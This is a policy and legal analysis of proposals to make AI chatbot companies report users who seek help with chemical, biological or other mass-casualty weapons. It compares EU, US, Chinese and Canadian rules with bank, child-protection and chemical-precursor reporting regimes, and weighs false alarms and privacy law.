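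Much of the argument at the hearings has been about hate speech and a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) told the committee about both, and about how many issues the bill leaves to regulation. Police notification is one of the matters the bill leaves for later. Changing "should" to "must" in section 17 would not be enough by itself, because the sentence describes guidelines. Parliament would have to write a separate duty and a penalty for ignoring it.

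### Does the EU already require these reports?

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act is probably the strongest existing duty in any democracy to report an attempt, if it applies to chatbots at all. It applies when a hosting service becomes aware of information raising a suspicion that a crime "involving a threat to the life or safety of a person or persons" has happened, is under way or is likely to happen. The company must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has.

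This report is about a person, so unlike a report to the AI Office, it goes to law enforcement in the EU state concerned. That can be the state where the crime is likely to happen, where the suspect lives or is, or where the victim lives. If the company can't tell which state is concerned, it must inform the authorities in the state where it is established or has its legal representative, or Europol, the EU's police agency, or both.

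A refused request could meet this test. The EU's 2017 directive on terrorism treats research into CBRN weapons as a terrorist offense when the person has a terrorist aim, and its recitals say that studying online can count as receiving terrorist training. A user who kept asking for a nerve agent and said which crowd he wanted to use it on would therefore give the company grounds to suspect a crime, whatever the model replied, though a chemistry question alone would not. A man planning to poison his wife has no terrorist aim, but the test could still cover him because a murder was likely.

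It is harder to say whether a chatbot is a hosting service. The Digital Services Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. Legislators adopted it in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it doesn't mention chatbots.

ChatGPT is arguably a host because it saves users' messages and files so that they can return to them, which looks a lot like storage at their request. The AI Act's recitals also support this reading, since they recognize that AI systems may be intermediary services, the broader class that includes hosting. But people use a chatbot mainly to get answers, which the company's own model generates, so storing the conversation could be incidental. The recitals' example is also a chatbot that searches the web, which would make it a search engine and not necessarily a host.

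The argument that the company hosts users' conversations seems stronger for saved ones, because Article 18 concerns what the company knows about a user, and the incriminating part is what the user typed. The argument is weaker for a temporary chat that the company keeps only for its own safety checks. A company that lets users publish their own chatbots or share conversations would also struggle to deny that it hosts that material.

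OpenAI refers a user when it finds an imminent and credible risk, while Article 18 requires only a suspicion, with no requirement of imminence. If ChatGPT is a hosting service, OpenAI's threshold may be too high for users in the EU. OpenAI reported none of the hundreds of people who asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, some of whom may have lived in the EU. That wouldn't prove a breach, because many of their questions may have given no reason to suspect a crime.

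Reporting under Article 18 also depends on what a company chooses to look for. The Digital Services Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users, and a company has to report only what it becomes aware of. A company is clearly aware of a flagged conversation that an employee has read, but it is less clear whether it is aware of one that only its software has flagged.

### The five test cases

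The table assumes the bills pass as written, H.R. 9477 covers the model in question and the developer operates where each law applies. The last column also assumes the chatbot is a hosting service. No column has a firm "yes" for both the refused user and the alarming test. The laws that cover attempts apply only where there is a suspect, because they deal with crimes. The American bills focus on models and can leave out the person using one.

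| Test case | H.R. 9477 | FRONTIER Act | China, Article 14 | Canada, Bill C-34 | EU, Article 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refused user | No, unless Commerce adds a trigger | No | Yes, if the user was engaged in an illegal activity | Guidelines may advise a report | Yes, if the requests suggest a crime that threatens life |
| The late discovery | Probably, as a near miss or proof of capability, within 7 days | No | Yes, on the same condition | Guidelines may advise a report | Yes, on the same condition |
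| The alarming test | Yes, within 7 days | No incident report, but a verifier may have to warn Commerce | No | No | No |
| The stolen weights | Yes, within 7 days, and some attempted thefts too | Yes, within 72 hours | Not unless a user of the service was involved | No | Only if the theft suggests a threat to life |
| The attack | Probably, as proof of capability | Probably not, with three deaths | Yes, once the provider discovers the user's part | Only if the killer might act again | Yes, promptly |

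## What do older reporting duties show about false alarms?

A law that covers attempts makes companies report suspicions, which are often wrong. Several industries already do this. American banks report transactions they can't explain, online services report suspected child sexual abuse, and European shops report people who try to buy bomb ingredients without a good reason. Companies that make DNA to order also report worrying customers, although in the United States they do so under federal guidance rather than a law. Banks and shops must report an attempt even if they turned the customer away, so a duty to report a refused chatbot user would have some precedent.

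The table compares these four kinds of reporting. The bank figures come from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency. The child-protection figures come from the *2025 CyberTipline Report* of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the clearinghouse to which OpenAI and other companies report.

| Who reports | Trigger | Reporting window | Recipient | Yearly volume | Evidence of use |
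|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks and other financial firms | For banks, a completed or attempted transaction of $5,000 or more that the bank has reason to suspect is illegal, or can't explain | 30 days, or 60 if the bank can't identify a suspect | FinCEN | 4.8 million (fiscal 2025) | About a tenth of the tax agency's new criminal investigations began with one |
| US online services | Awareness of suspected child sexual abuse material, online enticement or child sex trafficking | As soon as reasonably possible | NCMEC | 21.2 million (2025) | NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports as urgent |
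| EU sellers of explosives precursors | A suspicious purchase or attempted purchase of a listed chemical | 24 hours | A national contact point, usually the police | No regular EU-wide total | At least one foiled attack |
| US gene-synthesis firms (guidance only) | An order for a dangerous sequence from a customer whose purpose remains doubtful | None fixed | FBI | No official count | No official figures |

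### How useful are the reports?

Financial firms filed half a million more suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025 than in 2022. According to FinCEN, about 20,000 reports, or 0.4 percent of the year's total, named people whom five FBI programs were investigating for crimes from fraud to terrorism. The international terrorism program, the closest match to CBRN weapons, accounted for only 636 of them. Other agencies also use the reports, so the share connected to any investigation is higher, but most reports probably never become part of a case.

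The reports still have some value. Officials searched FinCEN's data almost 64 million times during the year, and in a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 users, 90 percent of respondents said the data had helped them identify new leads. But police mostly use the reports as an archive, to look up someone they already suspect. A report about a chatbot user who wants a nerve agent is supposed to reveal a person nobody suspects, so somebody has to read it when it arrives. Millions of doubtful reports would therefore be a much bigger problem for a warning system than for an archive.

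Only about one in 400 of the reports that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received was urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. The rest weren't necessarily mistaken. An image of abuse from 20 years ago is still illegal, but many copies circulate, and another report of the same image may not help anyone find the child. More than 10 percent of the industry's reports lacked enough information to show where the offense had occurred.

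AI companies have added to this problem. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before. Amazon's AI services filed 1.1 million of them after detecting suspected abuse images in training data, and none contained information that investigators could act on. Character Technologies and X.AI were among the companies whose reports mostly failed to identify a jurisdiction. NCMEC notifies companies that keep sending reports with too little information, and by early 2026 it had seen significant improvements from Amazon and X.AI. Feedback from the recipient can apparently improve reporting fairly quickly, at least when the problem is missing information.

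The EU's rules on explosives precursors, ordinary chemicals that people can turn into bombs, are the closest precedent for weapons questions. In 2015 a German shop's report of a suspicious purchase helped police stop a planned attack on a cycling race in Frankfurt. But terrorists used homemade explosives in Paris later that year and in Brussels in 2016, while a reporting duty was in force. Some buyers had learned to spread their purchases over different shops and dates.

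The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2017) attributed a rise in reports of suspicious transactions to sellers' greater awareness of the rules, and said it was too early to draw conclusions from the data. The EU replaced the rules in 2019, and the Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) described an evaluation of the new ones as still under way. One foiled attack is a success, but nobody has published how many innocent customers sellers reported for each plot that police stopped.

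A reporting duty on sellers also misses people who don't buy anything. *Preparing Bomb Attacks by Exploiting Professional User Status* (Hübelbauer, 2026) discusses a 19-year-old Austrian who allegedly stole chemicals from his former workplace for a planned attack. Sellers and professional users must also report significant thefts, but only after they notice them. Open-weight models leave a similar gap in AI incident reporting.

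### What makes a trigger easy to apply?

Known child abuse images are the easiest to report without false alarms, because they are illegal whatever the user's reason for having them. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its digital fingerprint to a shared list, which 78 companies used at the end of 2025. A match with that list is enough to justify a report. Companies have the hardest time judging a question about a toxin, because they have to infer the user's purpose.

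Gene-synthesis firms have a task somewhere between the two. Software checks an order against known dangerous sequences, which is mostly matching. Staff then have to decide whether the customer has a legitimate use for the material, and can ask about the customer's laboratory and employer. Because the software checks orders first, staff need to make this decision for only a small share of customers.

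Precursor sellers also start with a list of chemicals. The EU regulation then names conduct that should make them suspicious:

- the customer can't plausibly explain what the chemical is for
- the quantity, concentration or combination is unusual for legitimate use
- the customer won't prove their identity
- the customer insists on an unusual method of payment, such as a large amount of cash

None of these signs proves that somebody is building a bomb, but a shop assistant can notice all of them without training in psychology. Banks have a vaguer task. They must report a transaction that is out of character for a customer if they know of no reasonable explanation. FinCEN recorded "other suspicious activity" in 3.2 million reports in 2025, more than any other category, although one report can fall into several categories.

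Lawmakers could base a reporting trigger for weapons questions on the precursor model. They would list the most dangerous agents, relevant activities such as production or dispersal, and the conduct that makes a request suspicious. That conduct might include rewording a request after repeated refusals, giving contradictory explanations, or asking how to keep suppliers from noticing. A reviewer could check the conversation for each of these.

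The list would have to stay fairly general, because a detailed one would show plotters what to avoid. The list would also miss harmless-looking questions, such as the ones Boko Haram members reportedly asked about motorcycles. The regulation partly solves a similar problem by letting the European Commission add chemicals when criminals change their methods.

*Closing the Reporting Gap (2026)*, an American law journal article, recommends child-protection law as a model for reporting threats. That law's reporting window, "as soon as reasonably possible," would transfer easily, but threats would be harder to recognize than known abuse images.

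The REPORT Act of 2024 extended child-protection reporting beyond images by requiring online services to report enticement, which means communicating with someone believed to be a child in order to commit a sexual offense or abduction. Companies usually have to infer this from messages, so Congress has already accepted a duty that depends on reading conversations and judging intent. Enticement reports rose by 158 percent in 2025, to 1.4 million, and in more than 800 of them an offender had traveled to meet a child. A similar duty for AI could also produce a very large number of reports, though NCMEC believes that the parallel rise in trafficking reports gives a more realistic picture of that crime.

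### Why companies report too much, or stop looking

FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, nearly all of it on TD Bank, which had failed to report suspicious transactions, among other violations. Federal law protects banks from being sued over these reports, so a bank that reports an innocent customer normally pays nothing. When a bank is unsure, its cheapest option is therefore to file a report, a practice known as defensive reporting.

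Paperwork also encourages defensive reporting. If a compliance officer has to write a memo explaining why a transaction wasn't suspicious, filing a report may be less trouble. In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal banking regulators told banks that they don't have to document decisions not to file. FinCEN hasn't published a count of defensive reports, so the scale of the problem is uncertain, but the incentive to file them is clear. AI companies facing fines for missing plotters would have the same incentive.

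A badly designed duty could also have the opposite effect. Fortune (2026) warns that AI companies might monitor less to avoid learning anything that would trigger a legal duty. This is most likely where a company is liable only for what it actually knew. A company liable for everything it should have known will tend to report everything.

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) avoids both extremes in its rules for online marketplaces. A marketplace must have "appropriate, reasonable and proportionate procedures" for detecting suspicious sales. One that has them but still misses a sale isn't liable under the regulation. This is the best of the older models for AI. It would penalize a developer that switched off its weapons classifier, but not a reviewer who made an honest mistake about a chemistry student.

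A short reporting deadline can also increase false alarms, because it gives a company less time to find an innocent explanation. In the British Retail Consortium's *Response to Amendments to the Poisons Act 1972*, retailers complained that a store noticing something suspicious on a Friday evening could not report it until Monday morning, so a 24-hour limit would force them to arrange weekend cover. A large AI developer can afford weekend staff, but smaller ones may be more like the shops, and might forward whatever their software flagged on Saturday without reading it.

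The 30 days a bank has to file a report would be far too long if someone were assembling a weapon. The EU precursor rule is a better guide because its 24-hour deadline starts only once the seller considers the transaction suspicious. For an AI company, the period would start after a reviewer had read the conversation. The law would also need to limit how long a flagged conversation could wait for review, or a company could postpone its deadline by leaving the conversation unread.

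### The arithmetic of rare plotters

Even an excellent detector flags mostly innocent people when its targets are very rare. Suppose that a chatbot has one billion users and that 100 of them are planning a CBRN attack. Over a year, the detector catches 90 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 of the other users. That assumed error rate is demanding. If each user has 100 conversations a year, it allows about one mistake per 10 million conversations.

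The software would flag 90 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people. If the law required every flag to go straight to the police, officers would investigate more than 100 innocent people for every plotter.

Now suppose that people review every flag, keeping 80 percent of the true ones and dismissing 99 percent of the false ones. The company would then report 72 plotters and 100 innocent people, so about 42 percent of its reports would be correct. At an hour per flag, the work would occupy only five or six full-time reviewers. Of the 28 plotters not reported, the software would have missed ten and the reviewers would have dismissed 18.

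Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter.

| Change to the example | Plotters reported | Innocent people reported | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| Software catches 99% of plotters instead of 90% | 79 | 100 | 44% |
| Software wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000 | 72 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Reviewers dismiss 90% of false flags instead of 99% | 72 | 1,000 | 7% |
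| There are 10 plotters instead of 100 | 7 | 100 | 7% |

How trustworthy a report is depends mainly, and about equally, on how rarely the company reports innocent people and how many plotters there are. Catching a larger share of the plotters barely changes it. The software and the reviewers contribute equally to keeping innocent people from being reported. Nobody knows the number of plotters, and no law can set it. For CBRN weapons it may well be under ten, in which case most reports would be wrong even with very careful review.

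The example is too optimistic in treating reviewers' mistakes as independent of the software's. A novelist's scene that a classifier wrongly flags may mislead a tired employee for the same reasons, so dismissing 99 percent of false flags could be harder than the example suggests.

The known numbers for weapons questions are small. Reporting everyone OpenAI banned for asking about poisons and biological weapons would have added only a few hundred names to its police referrals. Some dangerous users surely escaped notice, and other companies would file reports too, but nothing so far suggests that reviewed weapons cases would number in the millions, as bank reports do.

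The harm a false alarm does also depends on how the police respond. A chemistry professor reported by mistake suffers little if an officer only checks their name against existing records, but more if armed police come to their door at dawn. A hundred quiet checks would be reasonable to find 72 people planning mass murder, but a hundred raids would be much harder to defend.

### Do AI companies know enough to judge a threat?

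Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, doubts that AI companies can do this sorting well. In an essay for CIGI, he accepts that Canadian law requires doctors to report suspected child abuse and banks to report suspicious transactions. But he argues that those professions detect signs of a possible crime, whereas an AI company would have to interpret language and predict what someone will do.

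People often use violent language with chatbots when writing crime novels, playing games or venting about a bad day. A proper threat assessment also considers whether the person has the means and the inclination to act, based on psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons. An AI company usually knows none of this. Diab expects that a company with a legal duty to report would protect itself by reporting ambiguous conversations and leave the police to find the missing context.

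Much of Diab's argument is right. Fortune adds that predicting violence is hard even for trained mental health professionals, and content reviewers aren't clinicians. The comparison with banks is less clear than Diab suggests, because a bank must also infer a purpose from unusual payments. But a bank has checked its customer's identity and often knows the customer's income and occupation, while an AI company may have only an email address and a payment card. This difference supports Diab's conclusion.

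Marple, a former OpenAI investigator who also worked at Google, told The Star that a real threat is in some ways easier to recognize in a chat than in a search, because a search for "how to bomb" is extremely cryptic and a conversation contains much more. Marple still expects false positives from fiction, fantasy and researchers who invent credible threats to test a chatbot. Marple thinks lawmakers should make chatbot companies file suspicious activity reports, as banks do.

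Diab's argument is strongest for threats of ordinary violence, because almost anyone can make one and many people can find a weapon. For CBRN weapons, technical knowledge is a large part of what an attacker lacks. Someone who asks how an agent works, then how to produce it, and then for help with a step that went wrong has revealed something about their capability as well as their interest. A novelist needs a plausible scene and has no use for a working process. Such a conversation therefore provides some of the evidence that Diab says is missing.

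A technical request provides little evidence of intent, because the more technical it is, the more likely it is to come from a professional, such as a toxicologist, a vaccine researcher or someone testing the model's safeguards. False alarms about weapons would therefore fall heavily on scientists, while false alarms about violence would fall on writers and people in distress.

Scientists are at least easier to check. A developer could verify a scientist's employer in advance and provide an account for sensitive work, much as EU precursor sellers must ask business customers for proof of identity and the intended use. That should remove many false flags, but Hübelbauer's work on attackers who exploit professional status suggests that plotters could get verified too, so verified users would still need some monitoring.

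Lack of context can also be a reason to report. If a developer stays silent because it can't judge a user's intent, nobody can combine what it saw with what the police or a chemical supplier knows. Diab would prefer AI companies to develop voluntary standards with police and health-care professionals. Those standards would probably improve the companies' judgment, but each company would still decide whether to report what it had seen.

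### Would a higher threshold help?

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold for reporting, as OpenAI has done by referring only "imminent and credible" risks. In the worked example, suppose a stricter test leads reviewers to dismiss 99.9 percent of false flags but keep only half of the true ones. The company would then report 45 plotters and ten innocent people. It would spare 90 innocent people an inquiry but miss 27 more plotters than under the original test.

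A high reporting threshold reduces false alarms but misses some real threats. That trade-off would be good for a threat to punch a neighbor but terrible for nerve agents, where one missed plotter could kill hundreds and an inquiry can begin with a discreet check. The threshold should therefore fall as the possible harm rises.

For a short list of CBRN agents, a sensible test would be reasonable grounds to suspect that the user wants to make or use such a weapon, which is close to the wording in Canada's Bill C-34. To keep this test from becoming as loose as the banks' test, a person would have to read the conversation before the company reported anyone, and the suspicion would have to rest on specific conduct in the conversation, not just its topic.

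This threshold would exclude a student who asks once how a toxin affects the body, but include a user who spends a week trying to get a production method out of a model that keeps refusing, if nothing in the account suggests research or safety testing. Some of the users reported would be harmless, and a legislature should admit this when it sets the threshold.

### Experts between the company and the police

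A specialist body could receive the reports and pass on only the serious ones. Canada's financial intelligence center already does this for banks, and some Canadian commentators have proposed that a digital safety commission with trained threat assessors do it for chatbots. NCMEC does something similar for child protection, but it makes all its reports available to law enforcement and mainly sorts them by urgency and location.

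If such a body received the 72 true reports and 100 false ones from the worked example, passed on 90 percent of the true ones and removed 90 percent of the false ones, the police would get reports on about 65 plotters and ten innocent people. With a higher company threshold, they also got reports on ten innocent people but on only 45 plotters. The body does better in this comparison because it reviews doubtful cases that the company would otherwise discard.

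A national authority would achieve such results only if it knew more than the company did. Diab objects that it would still be working from fragments of conversation that reveal little about a person's real circumstances. Psychologists reading the same transcripts would add little, but an authority that also employed toxicologists and virologists could tell whether a method would work, which many company reviewers can't. If the law let it compare reports from several developers and check them against suspicious chemical purchases, it would also have some of the context Diab says is missing.

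NCMEC's data provide modest evidence that specialists notice things companies leave out. Its staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in reports from 2023 to 2025, while the reporting companies had labeled just over 11,000 as AI-generated. Labeling an image is much easier than judging a threat, but the gap suggests that a recipient shouldn't rely on the company's description.

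The sorting would take time, so a company that learned of an attack planned for tomorrow should call the police directly. The body also wouldn't resolve Diab's deeper objection that the whole system depends on companies scanning private conversations. Companies already scan them to enforce their own rules, but a legal duty would give the scanning a different purpose.

The body would also need protection from careless filing. NCMEC's experience with Amazon suggests that every report should include at least the relevant conversation with the model's replies, the reasons for suspicion and whatever the company knows about the user's location. The body could return reports that lacked these. Five online services sent more than 75 percent of NCMEC's company reports in 2025, so correcting a few large reporters can make a big difference. A handful of AI developers would probably send most weapons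 reports too.

### Counts without names

Companies could instead report only statistics, such as how many users they had flagged for weapons questions, how many they had banned and how many had received a usable answer. Officials wouldn't learn who the users were, so a user flagged by mistake would face only the company's own response, but the police couldn't use the reports to find anybody.

Counts would still be valuable, because companies hold records that could replace some of the guesses in the worked example. If developers reported how many flags their reviewers dismissed and how many users appealed successfully, officials could estimate how often the software was wrong. Police could add how many reports led to an arrest and how many turned out to be harmless. Plotters the software missed would remain unknown unless later arrests revealed that some had been users.

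Report counts would mean little without common definitions. AI-related child exploitation appeared to grow more than twentyfold in a year, but much of the increase came from 1.1 million reports that Amazon made after scanning training data. Weapons-misuse statistics should therefore count people, not messages, and separate cases flagged by software from those a reviewer confirmed. They should also distinguish poisons from weapons that could kill thousands.

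Lawmakers could require these counts a year before requiring any names. They would then know roughly how many people a proposed threshold would expose to a police inquiry, and could adjust the threshold before police received any reports.

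## Would compulsory reporting violate users' privacy?

Incident counts that name no users would hardly affect anyone's privacy, but a report that names a user and quotes their conversations could expose things they have told nobody else. Whether the law would allow such a report depends largely on whether the company must report only the misuse it happens to find or must also search for it. American and European courts have generally accepted duties to report but are much more suspicious of duties to search.

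### Reporting what a company finds, and searching for it

A duty to search would affect every user, not just those whose conversations a company has already flagged, as a duty to report does. Hannaford (2026), writing for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian group that opposes Bill C-34, points out that a system can't reliably identify every problematic conversation without examining all conversations. If 100 of a chatbot's billion users were plotting an attack, the state would be ordering the company to inspect ten million people's chats for each plotter.

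American child-protection law separates the duty to report from any duty to monitor. Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires an online service to report apparent child abuse material once it has "actual knowledge" of it. Under a privacy clause in the same section, the service doesn't have to monitor its users or scan for such material, so it can lawfully choose not to look and may then have nothing to report.

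The distinction is less clear for chatbots, because large developers already scan conversations to enforce their own rules. In *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (Osman, 2026), Taylor Owen, who advises the Canadian government on online safety, calls the privacy concerns legitimate but notes that this monitoring is happening without regulation, on terms the public doesn't know. This is a good reply to the claim that a reporting duty would introduce surveillance, but it doesn't help much if the law also stops companies from scanning less.

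A law can create a duty to search indirectly, as Canada's Bill C-34 does. Under section 12, operators need not search proactively for "harmful content," which the bill defines as seven categories, such as terrorist content and incitement to violence. A user's private remark that he means to poison his brother may not fall into any of them. Yet section 51 requires the chatbot to interrupt a user who expresses such an intention, which it can't do unless software reads every message. Hannaford is therefore right that the bill requires a kind of monitoring, although an automatic interruption is much less intrusive than a report to the police.

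### When does a company's scan become a government search?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, which usually needs a warrant to read private messages. The amendment doesn't restrict private companies, so OpenAI can scan its users' chats without a warrant unless it is acting as the government's agent.

The leading case on compulsory reports is the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Ackerman* (2016). AOL's filter flagged an email because one of its four attached images matched a known image of child abuse. AOL sent the email to NCMEC, the child-protection clearinghouse, as the law required, and an analyst there opened it and looked at all four images without a warrant.

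NCMEC is a nonprofit corporation, but Judge Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, concluded that it was a governmental entity. Congress had given it powers that no private citizen has, including the right to knowingly receive illegal images, and the federal government supplied up to 75 percent of its budget. The court added that even if NCMEC were private, it would have been acting as the government's agent. NCMEC had also opened the email and the other attachments, which AOL had not done, so it had carried out a search of its own. A specialist body that received weapons reports would probably be in the same position, even if Congress set it up as a charity.

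*Ackerman* was about the recipient of the report. For the company that does the scanning, the more important precedent is *Skinner*, a 1989 Supreme Court case on which the Tenth Circuit relied. Federal rules required railroads to test some employees for drugs and allowed them to test others. The Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government searches, because the government had encouraged, endorsed and participated in them. A law that ordered AI developers to scan chats for weapons questions would easily meet that description. If the law required only reports, scanning would remain the company's choice, and federal appeals courts have mostly treated voluntary scans as private even when the company must report what it finds.

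Copying the EU's rule for online marketplaces would be a problem in the United States, because penalizing a developer for switching off its weapons classifier would help a defendant argue that the classifier's scan was a government search.

A government search isn't always unlawful. The Supreme Court upheld the railroad tests because their purpose was to prevent accidents rather than to prosecute employees. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), it ruled against a public hospital that had tested pregnant patients for cocaine without their consent and given the results to the police. Requiring companies to scan chats so that a model can refuse to explain a nerve agent resembles the railroad program, but if the purpose is to give names to the police, the scanning looks more like the hospital's testing. Congress would take less legal risk if it required effective safeguards against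 weapons misuse, let companies choose the methods, and separately required them to report what they found.

### What may the police read?

In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four email attachments to images that its employees had previously classified as child abuse. Google reported the attachments automatically, without anyone opening them. A police officer in San Diego then looked at the attachments without a warrant and used descriptions of them to get warrants to search the suspect's email account and home.

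The government relied on the private search doctrine, which lets police repeat a search that a private party has already made. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument and threw out the conviction because the officer had learned more than Google's report contained and had viewed files that no Google employee had opened. A California appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion about the same four images. Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit's Interpretation of Private Search Exception to the Fourth Amendment* (2021) also describes growing tension among federal appeals courts.

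In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit held that police needed a warrant to open a file that Google's software had flagged as a match but no Google employee had opened. It added that the match might well have been enough to get a warrant. The court also rejected the government's argument that Google's terms of service allowed the police to open the file without one. An AI company therefore probably can't remove the warrant requirement by stating in its terms of service that it may share users' chats.

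These cases add a legal reason for human review, which also reduces false alarms. If an employee reads a conversation about a toxin and sends it to the police, an officer who reads it is repeating a private search. If the company's software forwards the user's whole history unread, the officer may need a warrant to open it. That warrant would also be harder to get than in *Maher*, because a match with a known image is much stronger evidence than a classifier's estimate of what a chemistry question means. In an emergency, such as a gas attack planned for tonight, the police could read everything immediately under the Fourth Amendment's exception for urgent circumstances.

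The Supreme Court has suggested that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for records they share with a bank or a telephone company, which makes banks' suspicious activity reports fairly easy to defend. But *Ackerman* notes that lower courts had only begun to consider whether this applies to email, and that the Sixth Circuit had found the contents of emails protected. A chat about someone's illness or marriage is more like an email than a bank statement, so lawmakers who copy the bank model shouldn't assume that it would be constitutional for chatbots.

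### The Stored Communications Act

Under the Stored Communications Act, a federal law passed in 1986, communications services generally can't give the contents of messages to the government without legal process. An emergency exception allows a service to disclose them if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

The exception allows disclosure but doesn't require it, and it resembles OpenAI's "imminent and credible" test. Like that test, it works poorly in slow-moving weapons cases, so a company that reported a would-be poisoner long before an attack might be breaking the law. Congress dealt with this problem in child protection by adding an exception for reports to NCMEC, and a weapons-reporting law would need a similar one.

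The act also may not cover chatbots at all. Congress wrote it for services that carry messages between people and for services that store or process customers' data. A user's message to a chatbot goes to the company's own model, so the company is arguably the recipient, and the act doesn't stop a recipient from sharing a message. The rules on storage and processing fit chatbots better, but they protect the contents of chats only if the company has no authority to access them for purposes other than storage and processing. Many AI companies use chats to train models or check for misuse.

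If the act doesn't apply, companies have more freedom to report users, and users' privacy depends more on policies that the companies wrote themselves. If it does apply, a company that reports a slow-moving plot could be sued. A reporting statute should settle whether the act applies, because a company that is unsure will probably wait for an emergency before reporting.

### Europe: a legal basis and a filter

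The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a lawful basis for giving a user's data to the police. Three of the bases it recognizes could cover a report about a weapon:

- **Legal obligation.** The company must report because EU or national law requires it, as Article 18 of the Digital Services Act does if a chatbot is a hosting service.
- **Vital interests.** The disclosure is necessary to protect someone's life.
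- **Legitimate interests.** The company has a good reason to disclose, and the user's rights don't outweigh it. The GDPR's recitals accept reporting a possible crime to a competent authority as such a reason.

Under the GDPR, a legal obligation is a lawful basis for disclosing personal data only if it comes from EU or member state law. If California required OpenAI to name a user in Lyon, OpenAI would need another basis and would also have to satisfy the rules on sending data outside the EU. Chats often reveal a user's health, religion or politics, which the GDPR protects more strictly than other personal data. That is a reason to report the relevant passages instead of the whole account.

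EU law restricts compulsory searching much more tightly. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law ruled out ordering a Belgian internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music, indefinitely and at its own expense, partly because of the effect on customers' data and their freedom to receive information. In 2019 the court allowed a narrower order requiring Facebook to remove copies of a specific defamatory post. A similarly specific order could cover a known image, but weapons questions have no fixed wording, so software has to judge the meaning of everything users write.

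The Digital Services Act's ban on general monitoring duties protects only intermediary services. A company that tried to avoid Article 18 by denying that it is an intermediary service would weaken its claim to that protection. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would still limit what a government could order.

The most useful European precedent on compulsory reporting is *Michaud v. France* (2012), in which a Paris lawyer challenged rules requiring lawyers to report suspicions of money laundering. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, accepted that the rules interfered with lawyer-client confidentiality but unanimously upheld them, relying on two safeguards. The duty applied when lawyers helped with financial or property deals, as other professionals also do, but not when they defended clients in court. Lawyers also reported to the head of their bar, who checked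 that the legal conditions were met before passing anything to the financial intelligence unit.

A weapons-reporting law could copy both safeguards by covering a short list of CBRN agents and sending reports through a specialist body. The comparison with lawyers partly favors reporting, because the court upheld the duty even though lawyer-client confidentiality has unusually strong protection. But the French lawyers knew their clients and reported what they came across in their work, whereas an AI company's reports begin with software that scans every user's messages. *Michaud* therefore supports a duty to report, but offers little support for requiring companies to scan messages.

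### Canada: what is a reasonable search?

Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable searches. The Charter Statement on Bill C-34, which the government tabled in the House of Commons on October 19, 2026, sets out the general test. A law that authorizes a search must balance privacy appropriately against the state's interest and intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. The statement is meant to inform debate and isn't a legal opinion on whether the bill is constitutional.

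Geist (2026) notes in *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill* that most of the statement repeats the one for Bill C-63, an earlier online-harms bill that never passed. According to Geist's *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, the Justice Department's analysis of that earlier bill relied on its exemption for private messages and its lack of any duty to search. Bill C-34 still has both features, but its exemption doesn't cover chatbots, so the old reasoning supports the chatbot rules less than it supports the rest of the bill.

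The bill lets the company decide whether to notify the police, so the constitutional question would become much more serious if Parliament made notification compulsory. Hannaford argues that reports could give the police private communications that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. Hannaford draws on several Supreme Court of Canada decisions, including *Duarte* (1990), under which the state can't use an intermediary to get around the Charter, and *Spencer* (2014), under which police need a warrant for a subscriber's identity even when the internet provider is willing to hand it over.

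Another decision, *R. v. Cole* (2012), suggests how a reporting law could comply. A school technician found nude photographs of a student on a teacher's work laptop, and the school board gave the laptop and copies of files to the police, who examined them without a warrant. The court held that the police had violated the teacher's rights, even though the school had acted lawfully. But it accepted that the police could have held the material safely while they applied for a warrant. On that reasoning, a company could alert the police to a dangerous conversation, and a judge could then decide whether to let them read the rest of the account.

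Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, PIPEDA, already permits some reports. A company may volunteer information to a government institution if it reasonably believes the information relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit. It may also disclose a person's information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but it must then promptly notify that person in writing.

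### Would people stop asking questions?

Hannaford predicts that users who know the police may see their chats will avoid sensitive topics altogether. This could do harm. A parent whose child has swallowed a cleaning product needs to ask about poisons quickly, without worrying how the question looks. Someone afraid of a violent relative may need to describe the threat in detail. Researchers have good reason to ask about pathogens, and a police inquiry could damage their careers even if it found nothing.

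The best-known evidence that surveillance discourages reading is a 2016 study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, who examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, including chemical and biological weapons. Traffic fell abruptly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance, and the longer-term trend also turned downward. Most of those readers were surely harmless, so the drop is reasonable evidence that fear of surveillance stops people with legitimate reasons from learning about weapons.

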